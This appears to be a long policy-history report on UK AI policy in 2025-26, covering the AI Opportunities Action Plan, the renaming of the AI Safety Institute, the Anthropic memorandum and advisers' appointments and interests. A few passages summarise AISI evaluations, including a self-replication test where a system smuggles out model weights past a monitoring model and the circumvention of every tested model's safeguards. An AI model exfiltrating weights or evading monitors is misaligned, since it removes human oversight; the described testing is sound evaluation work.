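The AI Opportunities Action Plan contains one sentence on protecting people as a duty in its own right. In it, Clifford wrote that the government "must protect UK citizens from the most significant risks presented by AI" and build public trust, with particular attention to marginalised groups. In the next sentence, he wrote that it must do this "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential".

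He relied much more on the argument that safety helps adoption. Good regulation and testing, he wrote, "can fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption", because businesses invest when they know the rules. Michelle Donelan had made much the same argument for safety in April 2023. Kyle repeated it six weeks after the plan came out, when he renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he told MPs that none of the prosperity promised in the plan was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents".

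Clifford also presented safety as a national asset. He listed Britain's leadership in AI safety, along with its universities and start-ups, among the strengths the plan could build on, and called AISI's success "a significant and growing source of international influence". He cited the British cybersecurity industry as an example of how rules and testing can create business. Ministers responded to this point in their reply to recommendation 29, promising to look for ways of "growing the domestic AI safety market".

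In 2023 the official case for safety started with the dangers. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "significant risks", and AISI's founding paper listed them, from help with weapons to loss of control. Clifford used much the same phrase but named none of these dangers. He predicted that systems able to "reason, plan and act" would arrive very soon, then moved straight to their economic consequences. By then AISI had been studying whether people could keep control of such systems for more than a year.

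The account of AISI's purpose changed in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), later described its original aims as building a scientific understanding of advanced AI and its risks, helping developers "strengthen security and alignment before models are released", and giving ministers independent evidence. Clifford argued for funding it so that Britain would stay ahead of other countries, keep its international influence and go on attracting the best safety researchers. These reasons would apply equally to any successful scientific facility, though an adviser who wanted to save the institute might well have chosen them because they were sensible things to tell a finance ministry.

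Clifford wrote that the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" for AI seemed much greater than the risks of doing the opposite. He called this an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from having used existing systems and improved its infrastructure. If progress continued, Britain would have a stake in a technology that might otherwise be under foreign control. He was comparing the risk of missing out with the risk of wasting money by overinvesting, and he left harm from the systems themselves out of the comparison.

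When Starmer launched the plan, he turned Clifford's claim about investment into a case against caution. Just Security's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* quotes him describing caution about new technology as a fear that makes people miss opportunities, and saying that "the far bigger risk" was being left behind. This nearly reversed the order that Hogarth had defended to the Lords in 2023, which put the dangers first.

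### The missing law on frontier AI

Clifford wrote very little about the law that Labour had promised for developers of the most powerful models. He had good reason not to discuss it, because Kyle had kept the law separate from the review, but the terms of reference did not prevent him from doing so.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan covered the regulation of frontier models in two sentences at the end of recommendation 23. It said it was "essential to act quickly" so that companies would know how the government planned to regulate these models, and that any regulation should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" AISI had built up. It did not discuss whether the government should pass a law, what a law should require of companies, or whether AISI should become a statutory body.

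Clifford's one condition can be read in two ways. AISI could test models before release only because companies let it, and a badly designed law might have made them less willing to cooperate, so a safety researcher could reasonably have asked for the same protection. But a company that wanted to keep the voluntary system could have used the same words to oppose binding rules, and nothing else in the plan shows which purpose he had in mind.

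On paper, ministers committed to more than he had recommended. They again promised a consultation and a statutory AISI, this time giving spring 2025 as the date. Listing growth first, they said the law would provide certainty "to help kickstart growth" and protect the country from critical risks.

Spring passed without a consultation. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, began her answer with the economic benefits of AI. She then said that, as the Action Plan had set out, most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the regulators of the sectors where people use them. That phrase does not appear in the plan. Her summary had some basis, since Clifford had praised Britain's existing approach and wanted to preserve it, but he had also asked for a quick decision on frontier models. Clark used his plan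 to explain a policy on ordinary AI products, although the MP had asked about the body that tests the most powerful ones.

Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) mentioned "widespread rumours" that the Conservatives, late in their time in office, had also been preparing to legislate on AI safety. A year after the plan, the law firm Lewis Silkin blamed the continued delay in legislating on a "Washington effect", in which American reluctance to regulate discouraged other governments from regulating. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) also claimed that stronger AI legislation had not been among the previous year's commitments. Clifford's recommendations included no such commitment, but the government's reply to recommendation 23 did. When Narayan set out the government's response to a series of frontier AI incidents in September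 2026, he still did not mention a law on frontier developers.

### The critics and Clifford's case

Natasha Buckley and Pia Hüsch of RUSI wrote that safety and security, priorities under Sunak, "no longer feature prominently". They acknowledged that the plan abolished nothing and confirmed AISI's importance, but thought it contributed to a new narrative about growth and sovereign capability. They are right about the emphasis, but they compared one document, written to a growth brief, with the whole of Sunak's policy. Labour was supposed to set out its safety policy in the law and the consultation, and its failure to produce either is better evidence that its priorities changed than the contents of Clifford's plan.

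The critic in Just Security objected to the plan's whole attitude to risk, which the critic thought reflected the ethos of venture capital, and cited Clifford's call for "early tolerance for scientific and technical risk". In context, Clifford was calling for public investment in start-ups that may fail, not for exposing the public to unsafe products. The criticism applies better to the central body in recommendation 28, where the tolerance for risk would extend to products that existing rules keep off the market.

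*UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, led with the proposal to centralise regulation if sector regulators did not promote innovation enough. Just Security quoted a senior lawyer at the firm, who warned that a regulator who put people's rights ahead of innovation might be "sidelined and overridden". Although Clifford said he wanted safe adoption, he proposed to measure regulators by how much innovation they had enabled, how fast they issued guidance and licences, and what they spent on AI, but not by how much harm they had prevented.

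Just Security also complained that the recommendations mainly reflected the views of technology entrepreneurs. Clark said that Clifford had consulted start-ups, industry, academia and civil society, and the terms of reference had required him to interview regulators. The plan's footnotes partly support the criticism. Clifford's figures for time saved by AI assistants rest on "business leader interviews", and his estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from the report *Google's Impact in the UK*. He cited no interviews with regulators or civil society groups, although he may have held some.

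Clifford made his own case for combining growth and safety in the chapter on sovereign AI. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, perhaps until it became "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security". He argued that the people and countries that build the most capable systems will decide how those systems behave and what values they reflect, including "their approach to safety", and that a country that only buys them will have to accept those decisions. On this view, Britain needed its own companies at the frontier, which the state would have to help create, and their growth would give the country a say in AI safety.

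The argument is weak where it assumes that owning part of a company brings influence over how safely it works. Clifford did not explain which decisions the unit would ask to influence or what it would do if a company refused. A national champion trying to catch up with stronger foreign rivals might also be under more pressure to hurry than those rivals. Britain already had some influence over the leading American companies through AISI without owning any of them, as Clifford had pointed out when recommending more money for the institute.

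In their reply to recommendation 50, ministers promised partner companies access to AI Growth Zones, data, skilled people and the security services. They did not repeat Clifford's demand that Britain get influence over the governance of frontier AI in return, and they did not make his link between growth and safety part of the new unit's job.

Clifford later gave a different reason for the sovereignty chapter. In *Going for Growth*, a BBC interview broadcast in April 2026, he said he worried that AI would concentrate wealth and power. He said a country would face a huge problem at home if AI transformed its economy and it had "no AI companies" of its own. He wanted growth so that ordinary people could "get a pay rise", and thought redistribution alone would not achieve this. This argument is about who will share in the profits of AI, and it does not depend on whether the technology is safe.

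Some of Clifford's critics on the left share his worry about the power of the big technology companies. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) argued that Labour's approach risked strengthening these companies' monopolies and sidelining public benefit. It favoured wider access to the technology, independent research and forms of ownership that serve the public. Clifford wants the state to back British competitors, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether new private companies are a remedy.

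### How much the government had done by January 2026

The government's latest count, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, reported on 29 January 2026 that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Three months later the BBC's presenter nevertheless introduced Clifford's plan as one that "has been enacted in full".

Ministers agreed to 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations and partly agreed to two, on a dataset of British media and on visas for graduates of top foreign universities. On the remaining one, reforming copyright law to make it easier to train AI on published work, they said only that they had launched a consultation. The count of progress was also based on the government's own promises, which were often weaker than what Clifford had proposed. In many replies DSIT had promised only to "explore", "scope" or "consider" a proposal, which it could do without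 carrying the proposal out.

The government had moved furthest on infrastructure and investment. It had named five AI Growth Zones, which it credited with £28.2 billion of investment, and promised £2 billion to expand public computing. According to an official summary, Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) between 2024 and 2025, and the target for 2030 was 420. Edinburgh was to get a national supercomputer after all, with £750 million of public money, compared with the £800 million that Labour had withdrawn in 2024. James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital, chaired the Sovereign AI Unit, which had up to £500 million.

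The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, and by January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. Clifford's headhunting idea had helped it hire technical staff, through a new government recruitment team that included people from Google DeepMind and X. AISI was also working with DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre on secure computing systems, as recommendation 5 had implied. But in its account of AISI's year, the government did not mention the consultation on a frontier AI law or the promised change to make the institute a statutory body, both of which it had scheduled for the previous spring.

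Progress on regulators and assurance was patchier. Lewis Silkin found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation and had done nothing to reform copyright rules. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. DSIT had set up an £11 million assurance fund that would not take applications until the spring. The progress report did not mention the larger AISI grants programme that Clifford had wanted. Regulators had received some money for AI skills and were due to start reporting annually on how they enabled innovation.

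The government had also asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox covering the whole economy, in which companies could try products "that current regulation hinders". This was close to the radical option in recommendation 28, which ministers had passed over in their reply a year earlier. *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), from the trade body techUK, welcomed the progress report and counted computing among the areas where most had happened, but its main message was that the plans now had to be carried out.

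Work continued after the January count. In June the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) set out the sector champions' proposals, which Clifford had called for in recommendation 48. In October, under a new prime minister, the Treasury announced another £60 million for sovereign AI investments and another £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

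## How the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, a month after the government published Clifford's plan, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. He kept its leaders and most of its research but ruled out work on bias. Three days earlier, Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and critics soon connected the two decisions.

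### The refusal in Paris

The AI Action Summit in Paris was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Dozens of countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration committing them to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Britain and the United States did not sign it.

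LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported Downing Street's explanation that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security". Downing Street complained that the declaration offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, gave a fellow peer almost the same explanation in July. Downing Street also denied that Britain was following the Americans. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government agreed with much of the text and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

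RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interpreted the refusal more kindly, as a sign that Britain was willing to defend the Bletchley legacy. The official reasons fit this, because a government that wanted less talk of danger would be unlikely to complain that a text neglected national security. But the United States, the other country that refused, had the opposite complaint. Its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

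### The announcement in Munich

Axios, citing unnamed sources, also broke the news of the renaming on 13 February. In a statement to Axios, Kyle called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress" and promised to concentrate on its most serious risks.

The next day, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists who were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". They were studying whether AI could help people to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. He reported that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of every model it had tested. He had told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer released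 them openly, and to share the results with allies but not the public. He assured companies that the tests were "not a barrier to market access".

The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, partly on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although his department said in the same document that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

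The press release did not mention loss of control, which led to some confusion. Just before the speech, Meyer (2025) concluded in a Fortune article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that AISI no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI "running amok". But Kyle said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and cited the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Much of the evidence in his speech came from the work of AISI's leaders.

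Meyer also thought Britain was falling into line with Donald Trump's administration. Vance's speech can hardly have caused the renaming by itself, since Kyle is unlikely to have agreed a joint team with the Home Office and a memorandum with Anthropic in three days. But Trump had been in office since 20 January, so Kyle had had time to adjust to him. The assurance about freedom of speech supports Meyer's interpretation. AISI had planned to study disinformation, but neither its founding paper nor its 2024 account of its evaluations listed freedom of speech as a subject. Kyle was probably responding to a suspicion more common in Washington than in London.

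### Who chose the new name

Kyle took responsibility for the decision. "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," he said in Munich, and he used almost the same words in a written statement to Parliament ten days later. The official documents do not identify anyone who suggested the renaming to him, and Axios did not name its sources.

Ian Hogarth, who had built AISI and was its chair, was the only one of the 2023 group whom the government quoted. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in the press release, and he called the criminal misuse team and closer work with the national security community "the next stage". Ministers' press offices do not publish quotations from people who disagree with the announcement, so his public endorsement is weak evidence of whether he had wanted the change, accepted it or argued against it first.

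The others left even less on the record. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, published three months before the renaming, described AISI's mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems" and gave no hint of a new name. It looked forward to the promised law as a critical step towards "the power and independence" the institute needed. Kyle did not mention that law in Munich or in his statement to Parliament. As a civil servant, Ilott could not have criticised the renaming in public even if he had disliked it.

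Geoffrey Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving the institute. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he wrote that the range of safe and useful things a government body could do had "seemed to have contracted" since he joined, before it "expanded enormously". He did not discuss the renaming, say when the range was narrowest, or blame anyone for the contraction. He called AISI his favourite job to date.

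Matt Clifford had become Starmer's AI adviser in January, so he was well placed to influence the decision, but he does not appear in the press release, the speech or Kyle's statement. In his Action Plan he had asked ministers to expand AISI and fund more research on wider AI safety, which suggests he was not preparing to narrow the institute's remit.

People who wanted to protect AISI could have had their own reasons to support the new name. The institute depended on American companies for access to their models, and Ilott and Leung had reported several joint tests with the American government. If that government had suspected the institute of policing speech, it might have lost both the access and the joint testing. This motive would fit the moderating explanation well, but nobody involved has described the decision that way.

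### Whether security had been the focus from the start

Hogarth's account is mostly right about the priorities of 2023. The UK government published his first progress report that September, and its first examples of risk were cybersecurity and biosecurity. National security officials sat on his advisory board. The government then chose misuse and loss of control as the two main subjects of the Bletchley summit.

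But his account leaves out part of the institute's original job. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government said it wanted the institute to test for effects on society, including biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". Hogarth himself had announced in September 2023 that the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, would help his team develop "social evaluations". When Rishi Sunak introduced the institute, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as The Independent recalled in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

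AISI had also done some of this research. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which its staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers for them, changing only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. In a second study, AISI repeated earlier research on image generators using newer models and found that they still produced stereotypes. It had prepared this work on bias for the Bletchley summit.

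Kyle's version is harder to defend than Hogarth's. He said in his written statement that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. The second claim is fair, since bias was never central to the work, but that doesn't show that nothing changed when his department ruled the subject out.

AISI had probably begun to lose interest in bias a year earlier. After describing the careers experiment in February 2024, it said its next studies of society would focus on psychological effects and what people come to believe. In November, Ilott and Leung still included "impacts on society" among their tests, but did not mention bias. The ministers' announcement therefore made official a choice the researchers had already partly made, and made it much harder to reverse.

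The meaning of "security" had changed too. In the founding paper, officials had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and AI safety as understanding and preventing harms of any kind, accidental or deliberate. By those definitions, research on whether a chatbot helps people build weapons or escapes human control is safety research. Kyle used "security" more broadly, to mean national security and crime prevention. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, pointed out that security usually implies an adversary, while safety also covers inherent faults. It warned that the new name could narrow the focus to threats from adversaries.

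### The criticism over bias

Birtwistle told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. He cited scandals over biased automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such problems could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Birtwistle's warning appealed to the government's own aims, since Clifford and Kyle both wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it.

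Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer when Fortune published the article. Kyle (2025) gave an answer on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance.

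AISI's founding paper said the institute should avoid duplicating other organisations' work, and it named several that already studied AI's effects on society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. Most outside researchers can test a model for bias once it is on sale, but AISI could examine some models before release, when a developer can still correct a fault easily. Kyle did not say that anyone else would use pre-release access to look for discrimination.

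Other critics thought he had changed too little. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written by Bhatti for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. Bhatti thought it had instead focused even more on "narrow AI risk". Clifford and Kyle wanted faster adoption as much as she did, but they had kept AISI studying dangers and given the job of promoting AI to others. Brad Carson, president of the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the label. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said, as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

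### What changed in the work

Most of AISI's work continued. The table compares its activities and resources before February 2025 with those in roughly the sixteen months after.

| Area | Before the renaming | Afterwards, to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | An early priority, with tests from 2023 | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025; later, simulated attacks with many steps |
| Chemical and biological misuse | An early priority | Continued as "dual-use science", with few details published |
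| Criminal misuse | Part of the general work on misuse | A separate team, working with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems | A 50-task test of self-replication; research on controlling AI systems |
| Alignment | Plans to support "novel approaches to safer AI systems" | A named research area |
| Effects on society | One of four original priorities | "Societal resilience" and "human influence" |
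| Bias | Studied in 2023–24 | Ruled out |
| Technical staff | 23 in February 2024; over 30 in May | More than 100 |
| Annual funding | £64.5 million allocated for 2024–25 | £66 million |
| Grants | An £8.5 million programme | More than £15 million available |

*Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is the best guide to the AI Security Institute's plans under its new name. It lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Only criminal misuse was close to new, though the founding paper had mentioned "cyber-criminality". The government had given prominence to images of child sexual abuse in February, but three months later AISI was still describing them as an "emerging area" that it was exploring.

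The new crime research used familiar methods. AISI and other officials wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded the questions many times and put them to different models. Another model then sorted the answers into refusals, answers with little substance and answers with substantial content. AISI acknowledged that the tests covered only single exchanges in text. The tests measured whether a model would comply. AISI still planned to study whether the help would make someone a more capable criminal than an internet search would.

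Work on loss of control grew. AISI built a 50-task test of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help. In one task, a system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while it does a legitimate job and another model monitors it. In December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for autonomy alongside those for cyberattacks. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

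Irving's essay describes how the alignment work developed. Soon after he started in April 2024, AISI set up a team to study safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. It later split this team into several. Irving's own specialism shifted from safety cases to alignment, while he spent most of his time advising other teams, particularly on catastrophic risks. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed alignment and control as separate research areas. These subjects have little to do with criminals or hostile states, so the narrowing that the Center for AI Policy feared had not happened in these areas.

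Meyer's claim that AISI would stop watching "societal risks" also proved too broad. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who had joined to lead the work on societal impacts, was still a research director in mid-2026. Under the heading of human influence, his colleagues studied whether AI can manipulate or deceive people, which the founding paper had listed among AI's effects on society. In April 2026 AISI published research on reducing sycophancy in language models, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In May it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that included societal resilience. AISI kept research on societal effects when it could present the work as a question of manipulation or national resilience, but it dropped research on discrimination, which had been in the same programme.

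In October 2024, AISI opened a grant programme on systemic safety, the risks that arise as AI spreads through society. The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The AI Security Institute still awarded 20 of these grants in April 2025, two months after the renaming. Its first fund under the new name, announced in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse, protecting critical industries, and keeping powerful systems under human oversight.

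Labour had roughly kept the Conservatives' promise of steady funding, and the institute had become much larger than it was in its first year. The staffing and budget figures give no sign that ministers were letting the institute decline. In February 2024 the UK government reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year, so some of the later growth probably came before the renaming. The annual budget of £66 million was only about 2% above the amount set aside for 2024–25, and inflation will have more than cancelled the difference.

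The renaming is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers were recast as security officials. They kept studying most of the same dangers, including the ones furthest from ordinary security work. "Recasting" better describes the change in how the government justified their research. Hogarth supported the new justification by describing the institute's early years more narrowly than his own reports had.

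### The agreement with Anthropic

Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. He and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had signed the agreement on 13 February. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the government and Anthropic would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and consider work on scientific research, supply chains and support for start-ups. DSIT would also get insights from Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on usage data from its Claude models to study AI's place in the economy.

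In the paragraph on AISI, DSIT and Anthropic agreed to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI and to try to reduce those risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". A government institute would therefore keep examining Anthropic's models while, under the same document, the company might help to improve public services.

The government credited the agreement to its new Sovereign AI unit. Clifford had proposed the unit as a way to build up British companies, but its first publicised deal was with an American company. His influence on that week's events, if he had any, is easier to see in this agreement than in the institute's new name.

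Heidy Khlaaf had worked with Hogarth's taskforce in 2023, when she led the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits' side of their collaboration. By 2025 she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and she warned that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships" (Khlaaf, 2025). She mainly feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would let unreliable systems into military use. The same principle applies to public services, because AISI belonged to a department that wanted companies' products and so had a reason to dislike bad news about them.

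AISI's lack of legal powers made the problem worse, because it already depended on companies' goodwill to see their models before release. The promised law could have given it a right of access and some independence from DSIT. Instead, ministers added a second relationship they would not want to damage.

The memorandum was voluntary, had no legal force and did not commit the government to buy anything. AISI had tested Anthropic's models before the memorandum, and Hogarth had sold his shares in the company in 2023. Neither Khlaaf nor Meyer pointed to a test that AISI had softened or a finding it had withheld, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a case because AISI keeps many of its results confidential.

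DSIT soon chose Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic said that the project built on the memorandum. The government made a similar agreement with OpenAI, combining possible investment in AI Growth Zones with joint work on security risks. By May 2026 DSIT was both a customer of Anthropic and the parent department of AISI, which tested the company's models. That month a minister told Parliament that AISI had worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model before the company deployed it, according to Westminster Brief.

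## Summit-era figures in Downing Street and the technology department, 2025 to mid-2026

Keir Starmer made Matt Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser on 13 January 2025, the day the government published the Action Plan. Over the next fourteen months, Jade Leung, Ollie Ilott and Henry de Zoete also took new jobs working on Labour's AI policy. Meanwhile, ministers kept putting off the frontier AI law they had promised in 2024.

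### Clifford as adviser

Clifford's new job was to help ministers carry out his own plan. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), he was to advise on expanding the AI sector and encouraging its use in the rest of the economy, on attracting talented people and entrepreneurs to Britain, and on strengthening "sovereign" AI capability. He would also be an ambassador for the government's AI policy, particularly to the leading AI companies. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, had a team from No 10 and DSIT, and was unpaid.

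None of the four tasks concerned safety, AISI or the promised law. Clifford still sat on AISI's advisory board, so he could hear about its findings, but Starmer had not asked him to speak for it. In 2023 Sunak had sent him to work out with AI companies what safety measures frontier AI needed, but Starmer wanted his talks with the companies coordinated with the Office for Investment, which tries to attract foreign investors.

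An MP soon asked whether Matt Clifford was an unpaid special adviser. Feryal Clark replied that the government had "directly appointed" him, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Clifford had held the same kind of post under Sunak. His new term was due to run until 12 January 2026.

Particular decisions are hard to trace to Clifford's time as adviser because the government does not publish advice to the prime minister. The agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 fits his brief as ambassador, but the government credited it to the Sovereign AI unit. The AI Growth Zones, one of his main proposals, moved slowly while he was there. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. That December she told MPs that the government had named four zones, three of which she had announced herself (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the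 Secretary of State*, 2025). The fourth was Culham, which the government had chosen by the day Clifford started. Choosing sites and finding electricity for them takes time, so he may well have done some of the groundwork for the later three.

When he left, TechMarketView called him the "de-facto voice of national AI strategy" and a bridge between the two governments. It also noted that much remained to be done and doubted that the National Data Library would ever launch.

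### His investments and the conditions on them

The UK government first published a register of Clifford's interests on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his term as lead reviewer of the Action Plan ended. By February 2025 it listed 39 direct investments that he still held and six private funds. The companies included Helsing, a German maker of military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power. Clifford also declared that a relative, who had recently been on secondment to DSIT, was a scholar at GovAI, which Leung had helped to found.

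The most important of the 39 was his own firm, Entrepreneur First, because it owned parts of hundreds of start-ups that the register did not name. DSIT refused to publish a full list in January 2025. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer AI advisor has financial interests in almost 500 tech firms* reported that March that journalists had obtained one under freedom of information law. Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 technology companies, many of them in health and the life sciences. George Havenhand of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption said that withholding hundreds of declared interests raised "serious questions" about how well the department was managing them.

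The public had not been able to see the 449 holdings, as Democracy for Sale said. But most or all of the dozens of investments in Clifford's own name were in the register by then, so it was wrong to suggest that the public could not see those either. Clifford had also declared the full list to DSIT, so the complaint is more about the department's secrecy than his.

The UK government attached conditions to Clifford's appointment. They covered companies that make AI applications, models or safety tools, teach digital skills in Britain, or build computing infrastructure. While he was adviser, he could not make new investments in these companies, or change the size of an existing holding without written permission from DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official. He had to stay out of all public procurement decisions. He also had to stop making investment decisions for Entrepreneur First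 and advising its AI companies, and to wait ten weeks after leaving before he resumed. The firm could not invest in AI companies that he had coached since his appointment. The permanent secretary could lift some of these restrictions after confirming that he had no commercially valuable secrets.

These strict rules deal well with the simplest conflicts, such as an adviser steering a contract to a company he partly owns or trading on what he hears in a meeting, but less well with general policy. Clifford also had to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. Taken literally, this would have made his job impossible, because cheaper computing power or easier visas for engineers would benefit a large part of Entrepreneur First's portfolio. DSIT presumably meant the rule to apply only to particular companies and deals, which left him free to advise, as ministers had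 hired him to do, on the policies that mattered most to his investments.

### The argument over copyright

This problem became most acute over copyright. Clifford thought AI companies should be allowed to train their systems on copyrighted work, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, and the government had proposed an exemption from copyright law for AI developers. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, called the government's consultation "fixed" in the AI companies' favour and objected that ministers were listening only to people who stood to gain.

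Democracy for Sale found a second connection through the Startup Coalition, a lobby group part-funded by Google that had argued for the exemption. Ministers met the coalition about once a month to discuss AI regulation and copyright. Entrepreneur First owned shares in at least eight of the companies involved in the coalition, and its chief operating officer, Tom Shinner, sat on the coalition's board. The coalition listed Entrepreneur First as a supporter on its website. A spokesperson for the coalition replied that it existed to speak for British start-ups, so nobody should be shocked that it met ministers. Neither DSIT nor Clifford had answered Democracy for Sale's questions when it published the article.

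Gina Neff, who runs a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, said more broadly that many people in civil society were frustrated at how little access they had to technology policymaking. An unnamed industry source complained about ministers' decision to have one investor write the policy and "then accept all his recommendations the same day". That was not quite true. The main exception was copyright, where ministers had avoided committing themselves to Clifford's recommendation.

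They then retreated. By December 2025 Kendall was talking of a "reset", had set up four working groups with the creative and AI industries, and had promised a full response by 18 March 2026. In July 2026 she described the policy as on "pause", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Clifford, who had advised the prime minister for six months, had by then been out of the job for almost a year. But even after his time as adviser, the government did not do what he wanted on the subject where critics most suspected him of undue influence.

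### Why Clifford left

Clifford announced in June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July, more than five months before his term was due to end. He cited "family reasons" and a government spokesperson cited "personal reasons", according to Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months*. Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*, reported that he called his year with the government, including the review, a "tour of duty". There is no sign of a policy quarrel, and TechMarketView heard that he was still on good terms with Downing Street and might return. He remained chair of ARIA until September 2026, when Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he had stepped down because of a new job at Anthropic.

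### Leung's appointment

On 15 August 2025 Starmer appointed Leung, a specialist in the risks of AI, to succeed Clifford as his AI adviser. She remained AISI's chief technology officer. She had been head of research and partnerships at GovAI for nearly three years before joining OpenAI in 2021, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*. Clifford told followers that she was "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser" and would make sure Britain was "an AI winner".

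Her job description, in the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), can be set beside his.

| | Clifford, January 2025 | Leung, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Opportunities Adviser | AI adviser |
| Purpose | "seize the opportunities of AI and build the UK's AI capabilities" | "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI" |
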